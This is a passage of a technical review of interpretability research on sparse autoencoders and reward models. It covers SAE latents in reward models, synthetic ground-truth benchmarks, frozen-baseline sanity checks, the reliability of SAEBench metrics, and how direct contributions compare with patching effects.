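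On the Skywork model, the test would need three separate sets of prompts. The researcher trains the SAE on the first, which Nadaf estimates takes 8 to 24 hours on one graphics processor, and ranks the latents on the second. The third measures how much reward variance the top $k$ recover:

$$R^2_k = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(r - \hat r_k)}{\operatorname{Var}(r)}, \qquad \hat r_k = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} f_i\,(w_r \cdot d_i).$$

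The ranking should use the variance of each latent's contribution, $f_i(w_r \cdot d_i)$. Nadaf's library ranks by $w_r \cdot d_i$ alone, which ignores how often and how strongly a latent fires. Suppose one latent has $w_r \cdot d_i = 2$ and fires with activation 1 on one response in a thousand, while another has $w_r \cdot d_i = 0.2$ and fires with activation 5 on half of them. The library would rank the second latent lower, even though it contributes about 60 times as much variance.

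Even with this ranking, $R^2_k$ need not rise steadily. If two latents always fire together and contribute $5x$ and $-4x$ to a reward of $x$, the first alone gives an $R^2$ of −15 and the two together give 1. A swing like this would show that the individual contributions are large but mostly cancel, so a list of the top few is misleading. The coefficients should stay at $w_r \cdot d_i$, because fitting new ones to the top $k$ latents would hide this cancellation.

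To interpret the curve, it would help to compare it with one from a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity, and one from the trained SAE with $w_r$ replaced by random vectors. If 100 latents recover 80% of the reward variance but also 80% of the variance along an arbitrary direction, the concentration comes from the states in general rather than the reward.

The last step is ablation, which means removing a latent's contribution from the state. As with adding a concept vector, this is a real test only at an earlier layer, because at the head's input the score changes by exactly $-f_i(w_r \cdot d_i)$. The researcher should subtract the contribution from the original state and leave the reconstruction error in place, because replacing the whole state with its reconstruction can itself change the score.

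The size of that change is itself a useful measure. *SteerRM* (2026) applies SAEs with 131,072 latents to a reward model, although the SAEs were trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. It chooses between two sets of SAEs by comparing how well each preserves the reward model's behaviour after reconstruction.

### Ablating latents in a preference model

In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) ablated SAE latents in a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on hh-rlhf. They trained SAEs on six layers, from layer 2 to layer 20, with about 32,000 latents each. Ablating every latent would have taken too long, so they used attribution patching to shortlist 300 and ablated those one at a time.

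One latent responded to the phrase "I don't know". Removing it raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other latents responded to web addresses, repeated text and polite exchanges. Riggs and Brinkmann used them to predict how new text would score, and found, for example, that adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score. Such successful predictions are better evidence of what a latent does than a plausible name for it.

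The ablations left part of each effect unexplained. Removing four latents connected with the polite exchange cancelled its advantage for one wording of the answer but not for another. The SAE's reconstruction error could be responsible, because anything the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in the state when its latents are removed. The search may also have missed other latents, since it covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, out of about 160,000.

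The SAEs also got worse in later layers. At layer 20, the reconstructions had a high cosine similarity with the original states but left much of the variance unexplained. This can happen when all states share a large common component, which raises the cosine but doesn't count towards the variance. Riggs and Brinkmann suggest that the later layers of a reward model may not be sparse sums of features. If they are right, the variance test could fail at the head's input however well the SAE is trained.

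Commenters on the post asked whether the SAE had been necessary. One counted strings in the training data and found that "https://" appeared only in the rejected response 940 times and only in the preferred one 199 times. The counts for "I don't know" were 230 and 165. Someone might therefore have guessed both biases from the data alone, though counting strings wouldn't show where in the model they arise.

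### Reward models built on sparse features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, eliminated the error term by changing the model. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each sentence. They then discarded the SAE's decoder and all later layers of the model, and attached a linear head directly to the latents. The score of the resulting model, SARM, is

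$$r = \sum_i z_i w_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight in the head. In the version built from the 8B model there are 65,536 latents, of which at most 192 are active for any response. Zhang and colleagues trained the head and the remaining layers on Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs and kept the SAE's encoder frozen.

SARM thus has a known readout at the level of latents. It is also a good reward model. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2 with 4.3 billion parameters, while the Skywork 8B model trained on the same data scored 71.8.

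That result shows that a reward model can work well through a sparse bottleneck, but not which features the Skywork model uses, because SARM is a different network. What SARM's latents represent is also somewhat uncertain. The encoder was frozen but the layers below it were not, so reward training could add new information to a latent whose meaning had seemed clear beforehand.

Zhang and colleagues collected their examples after training and had GPT-4o describe each latent from the text that activated it. The signs of the weights look sensible. Latents described as harmful advice or offensive language have negative weights, and those described as ethical considerations or calculations have positive ones. But the descriptions fit the examples only loosely. One sentence about reusable code is an example for both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice", and the examples for "Derogatory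 and offensive" include a suggestion to live frugally and move house often.

The main intervention multiplied the head weight of the latent most associated with safety. Scores rose for good answers to safety prompts and hardly changed for other responses. With a linear head, each score must change by the latent's activation times the change in its weight. The experiment therefore shows which responses activate the latent, but the latent could represent something narrower than safety, such as the usual wording of a refusal.

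When Zhang and colleagues replaced the SAE's pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell from 73.6 to 68.4, still above ArmoRM's 66.5. Pretraining the encoder helped, but most of the performance did not depend on it.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from chat models, which have no reward head, and uses publicly available SAEs. It finds latents that fire more often on preferred responses than on rejected ones, or the reverse, and keeps the top 128 of each kind. Projecting a hidden state onto the 256 corresponding dictionary vectors gives 256 numbers, which a small nonlinear network turns into a score. Only this network needs training, on about 1,000 preference pairs per dataset. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of different inputs to the network for Gemma-2-9B.

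| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Selected SAE directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Activations of the SAE latents | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

The selected directions beat random ones by only 1.4 to 2.9 points. A gap this small is expected if the states vary mainly along a hundred or so directions, because 256 random projections then preserve most of the information and the network can learn to use it. The latents' own activations did no better overall than random directions, so the SAE's sparse code was not the source of the accuracy. The full state did at least as well as any of these inputs.

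Liu, Li and colleagues make a stronger case for SAE directions with a second experiment, in which the reward model filtered training data generated by the chat model. The chat model then scored 79.9 on SafeRLHF when the reward model used SAE directions and 78.7 when it used the full state. The gains on the other two datasets were smaller. They argue that SAE directions work better on unfamiliar text. But they compared the SAE directions only with the full state, so the advantage may come from using 256 numbers instead of 3,584. Repeating the experiment with random directions would distinguish between the two explanations.

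A direction that predicts preferences well may still be unreliable. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses SAEs to look for latents that predict preferences but are brittle when someone rewords a response without changing its meaning. A similar check on the SparseRM directions would be more informative than another accuracy figure.

### Using latents to alter preference data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, studied latents in reward models that already had an ordinary head. They trained reward models from Llama-3.2 1B and 3B on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs, and then trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on states three quarters of the way through the layers. To find safety latents, they compared each latent's total activation on chosen responses, $h_i^+$, with its total on rejected ones, $h_i^-$:

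$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}.$$

The constant $C$ prevents rarely active latents from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the highest-ranking latents for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 that received the top rating.

To test these latents, they ranked the preference pairs by how strongly the latents favoured the chosen response, swapped the labels of the top pairs, and trained new reward models on the corrupted data. The table shows the 1B model's scores on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench.

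| How pairs were selected | Safety, 0.5% swapped | Safety, 5% swapped | Chat, 5% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs swapped | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the reward model's score gap | 89.9 | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By GPT-4o-mini's ratings | 92.3 | 91.9 | 76.8 |
| By the 32 latents | 83.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Selecting pairs by latents damaged safety the most and left chat performance intact. The latents also helped clean the data. Removing the 4% of pairs they ranked lowest raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 for the 1B model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for the 3B model, whereas removing pairs at random changed it by at most about one point.

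These results are good evidence that the latents identify preference pairs from which a model learns about safety. They are much weaker evidence of how the original reward model computes its scores. Shi and colleagues never used the reward head to select the latents, and the models they tested were new ones trained without the SAE. A latent could detect safety-related text very well even if the original model's score didn't depend on it. In effect, the experiment uses an SAE to describe a dataset, which is the stated aim of *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026).

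The choice of latents also seems to matter little. When Shi and colleagues swapped 5% of labels, safety fell further than in the main experiment with a dictionary half the size (to 65.0), with twice as many latents (65.7) and with the last layer (63.4). A linear probe trained on the same states to separate chosen from rejected responses might have sorted the pairs equally well, but the study did not include one.

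In a small, direct test of the model, Shi and colleagues took a single latent that GPT-4o had linked to refusals and the discouragement of violence, and multiplied its activation by five. The scores of chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 on 20 safety pairs and by 0.02 on 20 chat pairs. The rise on safety pairs shows that the later layers turn this direction into reward. The near-zero change on chat pairs is weaker evidence, because multiplying an inactive latent by five leaves it at zero.

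Five times the normal activation is also outside the model's usual range, and Shi and colleagues did not test other directions of the same size for comparison. A fuller test would ablate all 32 latents at their natural strength, separately ablate 32 others that fire as often and as strongly on the same responses, and compare the effects on the score.

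## Testing sparse features against a known dictionary

A reward head can show how much of a score an SAE misses, but not whether the SAE's latents match the features the model uses. To test that, researchers need a known dictionary, which is a list of features they use to generate the activations.

### Building activations from known features

SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, uses a list of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $d_i$ of length 1. To generate an activation, the software chooses which features fire, gives each of them a strength $c_i$ (typically 4 or 5), and adds them up with a constant offset $b$:

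$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b.$$

It draws a normally distributed number for each feature, and the feature fires if the number exceeds a threshold. The threshold sets how often the feature fires, from 40% of samples for the most common to 0.05% for the rarest. Correlations between the numbers make some features tend to fire together.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also arranged 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A child feature, such as "golden retriever", can fire only when its parent, "dog", does, and two children of the same parent never fire together. On average, 34 features are active in a sample.

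There is no room for 16,384 perpendicular directions in 768 dimensions, so the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. On average, a feature has a cosine of 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. For $N$ random directions in $D$ dimensions, this overlap is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N / D}$, so it depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features. (The paper prints the formula without the 2, which would give 0.11.)

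### Measuring recovery

If $\hat a$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $a$, the explained variance is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Var}(a)}.$$

Researchers can compute this for any model because it doesn't involve the true features. The next two measures require the list.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is, despite its name, an average cosine. An algorithm pairs latents with features, using each at most once, so that the total absolute cosine is as large as possible. With $L$ latents, $N$ features and decoder vectors $w_j$ of length 1,

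$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} |w_j \cdot d_i|.$$

A perfect dictionary scores 1. A random one scores about 0.15 on SynthSAEBench, because every latent happens to lie near some feature.

F1 measures how well a latent's firing matches the samples where its feature is active. Suppose a feature is active on 100 samples, and its latent fires on 120, including 90 of those 100. The latent's precision is 90/120 = 0.75 and its recall is 90/100 = 0.90. F1 is their harmonic mean, 0.82. The benchmark pairs each latent with the feature closest to it in direction and averages F1 over the latents.

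A high cosine doesn't guarantee that a latent does anything useful. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that researchers usually ignore the sign of the cosine. A latent that points in the exact opposite direction from a feature then counts as a perfect match, even though it can never add that feature to a reconstruction, because latent activations are not negative. The paper traces one class of latents with no causal effect to pairs of features that point in opposite directions.

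### Results on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on 200 million samples each. Every SAE had 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there were features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

Standard SAEs compute all their latents in one step and use a penalty to keep most of them at zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, and BatchTopK SAEs keep only the largest activations in each batch. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the activation from only its first 128 latents, its first 512, and so on, which pushes general features to the front of the dictionary. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose their latents one at a time.

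Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best, with an F1 of about 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78, although their explained variance was poor. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed similarly to each other. Allowing more latents to fire raised recall but lowered precision.

For comparison, the researchers trained a logistic probe on the true labels for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974, so the activations contained enough information to detect these features linearly, and the SAEs did not capture all of it. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers tuned the probes' thresholds for F1 but counted a latent as firing whenever it was above zero.

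#### Why Matching Pursuit reconstructs well but recovers poorly

Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but low F1 and MCC. They start with the whole activation as the residual $r_0$. At each step, they find the latent vector $w$ with the largest projection on the residual and subtract that projection:

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (w\cdot r_t)\,w.$$

If the cosine between $w$ and the residual is $\rho$, the step removes a fraction $\rho^2$ of the residual's squared length, whether or not $w$ corresponds to a feature that fired. In 768 dimensions, the best of 4,096 random vectors has a cosine of about 0.13 with a given residual, so even a random dictionary would remove nearly 2% per step. In 256 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.23 and the step removes about 5%, so it is easier to reduce the error with the wrong latents when the same number of latents share fewer dimensions.

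The experiments fit this explanation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the number of features fixed. As the features became more crowded, the Matching Pursuit SAE explained more variance, but its F1 and MCC fell. The other SAEs explained less variance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this kind of overfitting may be why the simple one-step encoder has been so hard to beat.

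#### Closing the gap to the probes

SAEs have since caught up with the probes. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, one of the benchmark's creators describes running Claude Opus 4.6 in a loop to propose changes to the SAE, test them and write reports. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. Part of the gain came from LISTA, a 2010 algorithm that Claude found in the literature and adapted. LISTA computes the latents, then uses the reconstruction error to correct them. Making more than about three corrections increased explained variance but worsened feature recovery, much as Matching Pursuit did. A commenter reported an F1 of 0.989 with a different refinement, also found by Claude agents.

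These improvements may not carry over to language models. According to the post, Claude may have tuned the method too closely to one synthetic model. Early tests on language models gave mixed results, and one setting of the new encoder seemed to break in those tests.

The MCC of 0.84 is closer to perfect than it looks, because a decoder with 4,096 latents reached only about 0.87 even when the creator trained it on the true feature activations. A latent can fire at exactly the right times and still point in a slightly wrong direction if a related feature has no latent of its own. Suppose that "dog" has a latent but "golden retriever" doesn't, that half of all dogs are golden retrievers, and that both features fire with equal strength. The decoder vector that minimises the dog latent's reconstruction error is then $d_{\text{dog}} + 0.5\,d_{\text{retriever}}$. If the two features are perpendicular,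 its cosine with the true dog direction is $1/\sqrt{1.25} = 0.89$.

### A harder test in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found much lower recovery. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 independent features active per sample. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the correct target sparsity, so in principle they could match every feature. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with the nearest latent was above 0.8.

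In one version of the test, every feature was equally frequent. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, despite explaining about 67% of the variance. TopK SAEs, which keep exactly the $k$ largest latents for every sample, recovered 99.9%. BatchTopK differs mainly in letting the number of active latents vary between samples. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other three must have failed because of how they learn. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

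In the second version, some features were far more frequent than others. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Explained variance therefore did not reflect the roughly fivefold difference in recovery.

The SAEs mostly found the frequent features, as expected from the training loss. The firing probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10^{-5.5}$ to $10^{-1.2}$, so the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings, and the rarest half for less than 1%. An SAE could miss the rarest half of the dictionary and lose almost no explained variance.

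### Why the two studies differ

The two studies tested SAEs on different tasks and scored them differently, so an MCC of 0.78 and a recovery rate of 7 to 9% don't necessarily contradict each other.

Korznikov and colleagues' features were much more crowded. The cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour was about 0.36, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. Crowding makes it harder to tell which features are active. If $k$ features of equal strength fire in random directions, their combined projection onto an inactive feature's direction has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/D}$ times that strength. That factor is 0.21 for SynthSAEBench and 0.45 for Korznikov and colleagues' smaller space. Even to someone who knew all the true directions, about 40 inactive features in each sample from the smaller space would look at least as strong as a typical active one. In SynthSAEBench, this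 would happen for about one inactive feature in every 60 samples.

About half of Korznikov and colleagues' features also fire less often than the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench, and their rarest fire about once in 300,000 samples. But rarity can't fully explain the poor results, since three of the architectures did even worse when all features were equally frequent.

Dictionary width also affects the scores. With 4,096 latents, MCC averages over 4,096 pairs, so the 12,288 features without a latent don't directly lower an SAE's score. Korznikov and colleagues instead counted all 3,200 features.

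Finally, an average cosine gives partial credit to matches that a threshold rejects. If every matched pair had a cosine of 0.78, the MCC would be 0.78, but the recovery rate under the 0.8 rule would be zero.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench and measured the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent. The table shows the results with 100 active latents.

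| Architecture | Explained variance | Average cosine with nearest latent |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka came last here but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments on the same synthetic model. They did not test TopK, which again did best here. The two studies probably used dictionaries of different widths, because 4,096 latents could hardly average 0.825 over 16,384 features. They also used different training settings. A poor result in either study is therefore evidence against the architecture as trained there, not necessarily against the architecture in general.

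### Frozen baselines on real models

Researchers can't compute recovery for a real language model, so they judge SAEs by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether these measures could distinguish a trained SAE from one with random parts. They used three baselines:

- A frozen decoder keeps its initial random vectors, while the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each vector must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
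- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Sparse probing measures how accurately the single best latent classifies concepts such as a person's profession, where chance accuracy is 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

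| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

A language model also described latents and used the descriptions to predict when the latents would fire. The predictions were 90% accurate for the trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of the latents scored above 70%.

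No single baseline matched the trained SAEs on every measure, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match them is too strong. The frozen decoder came closest on sparse probing, and the soft-frozen decoder came closest on causal editing. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The differences were often small, though, which supports Korznikov and colleagues' narrower claim that a good score doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's features.

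The baselines are also not completely random. The vectors in the table's frozen decoder were sampled from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so they already reflected how the activations vary. With uniformly random vectors, explained variance fell to 0.430 and the sparse probing score to 0.669.

The soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has essentially no chance of lying within the allowed distance of any starting vector. A latent can partly represent a feature without reaching it. If its starting vector $w_0$ is perpendicular to a feature $f$, it can move to $0.8w_0 + 0.6f$, which has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. A random vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with it. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, a latent could still reach a cosine of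 0.31, and the sparse probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637.

The frozen encoder is the most informative baseline for sparse probing because the test uses only the encoder's output. Its accuracy of 0.638 is well above chance, which suggests that among tens of thousands of random detectors, some will correlate with almost any concept. The trained encoder's 0.083 advantage over the frozen encoder is therefore a better estimate of what training adds than its 0.221 advantage over chance.

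Some measures can barely distinguish a useless SAE from a trained one. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder baseline explained none of the variance and scored 0.500 on sparse probing, but it scored 0.485 on causal editing, close to the trained SAE's 0.527. A causal editing score near 0.5 on that model is therefore almost no evidence of good features.

Researchers can also randomise the language model instead of the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs fitted to random transformers had latents about as interpretable as those of SAEs fitted to trained ones. Like the sentiment classifier trained on a random language model, an interpretable latent may therefore describe the text rather than anything the model learned to compute.

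### Checking the benchmarks

The frozen baselines raise the question of which indirect measures, if any, track SAE quality. *SAEBench*, the standard test suite, has eight metrics and was released with more than 200 SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the suite's evaluations. He built synthetic versions of three of them and applied these to 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, where he could calculate MCC and F1.

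Sparse probing did best. Its score had a rank correlation of 0.49 with MCC for single features, using 16 latents, and 0.82 to 0.87 for combinations of features, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098 are both active". For rare features that the SAEs were too narrow to represent, the correlation was near zero or slightly negative, as it should be. But the single-feature test was too easy to show differences between good SAEs. Nearly all scored above 99%, while their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

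Two other metrics did worse. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions. It then removes the latents that matter most to one probe and checks whether that probe's accuracy drops more than the others'. TPP's correlation with MCC was −0.03 at the standard setting of 10 removed latents.

Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a probe on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. It then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. The correlation between SCR scores and MCC was 0.65 with 10 latents removed, but −0.64 with 500 removed.

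Chanin also included an oracle, an SAE with the true feature directions and the true activations of the first 4,096 features. Even at the standard setting, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. One likely reason is that the oracle stores the unwanted feature in a single latent, so removing ten latents also deletes up to nine other latents, some of which may carry information the probe needs. A worse SAE might spread the unwanted feature over several latents and lose less of that information when SCR removes them.

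SCR's correlation with MCC also ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across variants of the synthetic model. Chanin treats this as further evidence of unreliability, but each variant had only five trained SAEs. With five SAEs, the rank correlation between unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of 0.5, so much of the variation could be chance.

Evidence from real models is more convincing. As SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, their TPP scores fell at every setting that removed 50 or more latents. SCR scores fell at the standard setting for two of the four SAEs. Taken literally, these results would mean that training made the SAEs worse.

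#### What each metric can detect

Chanin damaged a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B in two ways. In one version, he shuffled the decoder vectors, so each latent fired as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. In the other, he used random weights and tuned the threshold to keep the same number of latents active.

| SAE | Sparse probing | Description test | TPP | SCR | Causal editing |
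|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.046 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.004 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

Sparse probing and the description test did not detect the shuffled decoder, because neither uses the decoder. Sparse probing still correlates well with MCC, which measures only the decoder, because the encoder and decoder of a normally trained SAE learn together, so a good encoder usually comes with a good decoder. The correlation can't be relied on when an SAE's encoder and decoder no longer match. TPP and SCR did detect the shuffling, even though they are poor at ranking intact SAEs. Splitting a reward model's score into latent contributions would probably detect it too, since that calculation uses the decoder vectors.

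Random variation limits all these comparisons. Chanin evaluated one SAE repeatedly with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to count as a real difference. For sparse probing with one latent, this threshold was 0.035, larger than the 0.029 gap between Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE and their frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three seeds and used a different SAE, so the threshold doesn't transfer exactly, but part of the apparent match may come from a test too noisy to show a difference. A newer version of sparse probing, with 113 datasets instead of 5, reduced the threshold to 0.004.

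The metrics also produced inconsistent rankings of the SAEs. The correlation between rankings averaged 0.44 for SAEs with very different designs, but only 0.08 for four similar Matryoshka SAEs. Researchers usually need to compare similar designs, so a change that improves one of these metrics may improve only that metric.

### The assumption of linear features

A real model may represent some concepts along curves or in several dimensions at once, unlike the synthetic data. An SAE could therefore fail on synthetic data and succeed on a real model, or the reverse.

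Earlier researchers looked for ground truth in trained networks, which avoids building in linearity. Chanin mentions two examples from 2024. One group tested SAEs on models that play chess and Othello, where the rules determine the position of every piece. Another built supervised dictionaries for indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers in both cases knew which facts were relevant but not how the model represented them. A chess model might store "there is a knight on f3" as a single direction, or it might represent threats and open lines instead. An SAE that found features for threats and open lines would score poorly even if it described the model correctly.

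Chanin and Garriga-Alonso answer the objection to synthetic data by pointing out that SAEs assume linear features. Their data are linear by construction, so a failure on them must come from the SAEs or their training, not from the nonlinear features that researchers often blame when SAEs fail on language models. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that correlations between features, which their synthetic data omit, would only make recovery harder.

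This reply explains the synthetic failures well, but it predicts failure on real models only if the synthetic task is no harder than the real one in other ways. Crowding is a reason to doubt this, because the synthetic features may be packed more closely than real ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that even ten trillion random directions in a model with 6,000 dimensions would have an average nearest-neighbour cosine below 0.1. SynthSAEBench's 0.15 is similar to what a billion randomly placed features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, and no plausible number of them would produce Korznikov and colleagues' 0.36 there. But real features are probably not placed at random, and related concepts may lie much closer together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right settings for crowding, correlation or hierarchy.

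The rise in F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 also means that the original result showed only that five existing SAE designs fell short of supervised probes, not that every SAE must. To test the assumption that features are linear, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose building synthetic models with other kinds of features, including curved ones, and comparing how SAEs behave on each with how they behave on language models. If SAEs trained on language model activations fail in the same way as those trained on curved synthetic features, but not in the way they fail on linear ones, that would be evidence about how language models store information.

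## Testing attribution against exact contributions and interventions

Researchers can check attribution scores for a reward model against two exact quantities. A component's direct contribution is the projection of its output onto $w_r$, while its patching effect also includes the resulting changes in later layers. The two can differ completely for the same response, so researchers have to decide which one a method should match.

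### Contribution and effect

Suppose a network has three components, E, A and B, that run in that order, with no final norm. E writes 1 along a direction perpendicular to $w_r$. A reads E and writes $2E$ along $w_r$. B reads both and writes $4E - A$ along $w_r$. A and B therefore write 2 each, and the reward is 4. Removing a component means setting its output to zero and recomputing the components after it.

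| Component | Direct contribution | Indirect effect | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Removing E stops A and B from writing anything, so the reward falls to 0. Removing A makes B write 4 instead of 2, so the reward stays at 4. The contributions add up to the reward of 4, but the removal effects add up to 6. The rank correlation between the contributions and the removal effects is −0.87, even though both columns are correct.

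Removing A while holding B at its original output of 2 would lower the reward by 2, which is A's contribution. In general, a contribution is the effect of replacing a component while all later components keep their original outputs. For a preference pair, let $u_c$ and $u_r$ be a component's outputs at the last tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. Ignoring the final norm, the component's contribution to the score gap is $w_r \cdot (u_c - u_r)$. Its patching effect is the drop in the chosen response's score when $u_r$ replaces $u_c$ and the later layers recompute.

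Whether direct contributions or patching effects are more useful depends on the question. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses direct contributions to find the attention heads that settle a conflict between examples in a prompt. Patching a head that detects the conflict would remove the conflict, so that head would appear to settle it. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies networks that fit formulas to data, found that circuits built from contributions were consistently larger than those built from patching. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, point out that contributions miss whatever a component does through later layers, which makes them least informative for early layers. In the example above, a list of contributions would leave out E, even though the whole reward depends on it.

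### Attribution and patching in reward-lens

Nadaf measured both quantities on Skywork and ArmoRM. He took the first preference pair for each of three qualities and calculated the contributions of all 64 attention and MLP blocks. He then patched the blocks one at a time, copying each block's output on the rejected response into the run on the chosen response. The table gives the rank correlation between absolute contributions and absolute patching effects.

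| Preference pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 (p = 0.0002) | −0.282 (p = 0.024) |
| Correctness | −0.255 (p = 0.042) | 0.125 (p = 0.33) |
| Safety | −0.067 (p = 0.60) | 0.075 (p = 0.56) |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Nadaf's main conclusion is that contributions do not predict causal importance in either model. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the rankings by contribution and by causal importance have their top entries at opposite ends of the network, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31.

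| Rank | Largest contributions | Largest patching effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP 31: 5.60 | MLP 0: 30.31 |
| 2 | MLP 30: 1.90 | MLP 1: 11.53 |
| 3 | MLP 29: 0.91 | Attention 0: 6.09 |

The late MLPs had patching effects near zero. On the correctness pair, the largest effects came from attention blocks in layers 9, 11 and 14, at 13 to 16 points each. Nadaf attributes the pattern to redundancy. He argues that parallel paths make up for a missing late MLP, while nothing downstream can recover what an early layer would have computed. He also suggests that a model with a single output can compensate more in this way than a model that predicts tokens.

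### A patch that may have missed the last token

Compensation requires a later component that can respond, as B did when A was missing. MLP 31 has none, because its output goes straight through the final norm into the head. With $u_c$ and $u_r$ as its two outputs, the patched score is

$$r' = \frac{\tilde w \cdot (h_L - u_c + u_r)}{\rho(h_L - u_c + u_r)} + b.$$

If MLP 31 contributes 5.60 points to the gap, replacing its output should lower the score by a similar amount. The norm could cancel that drop only if the patch also shrank the whole state in nearly the same proportion, which would be a coincidence.

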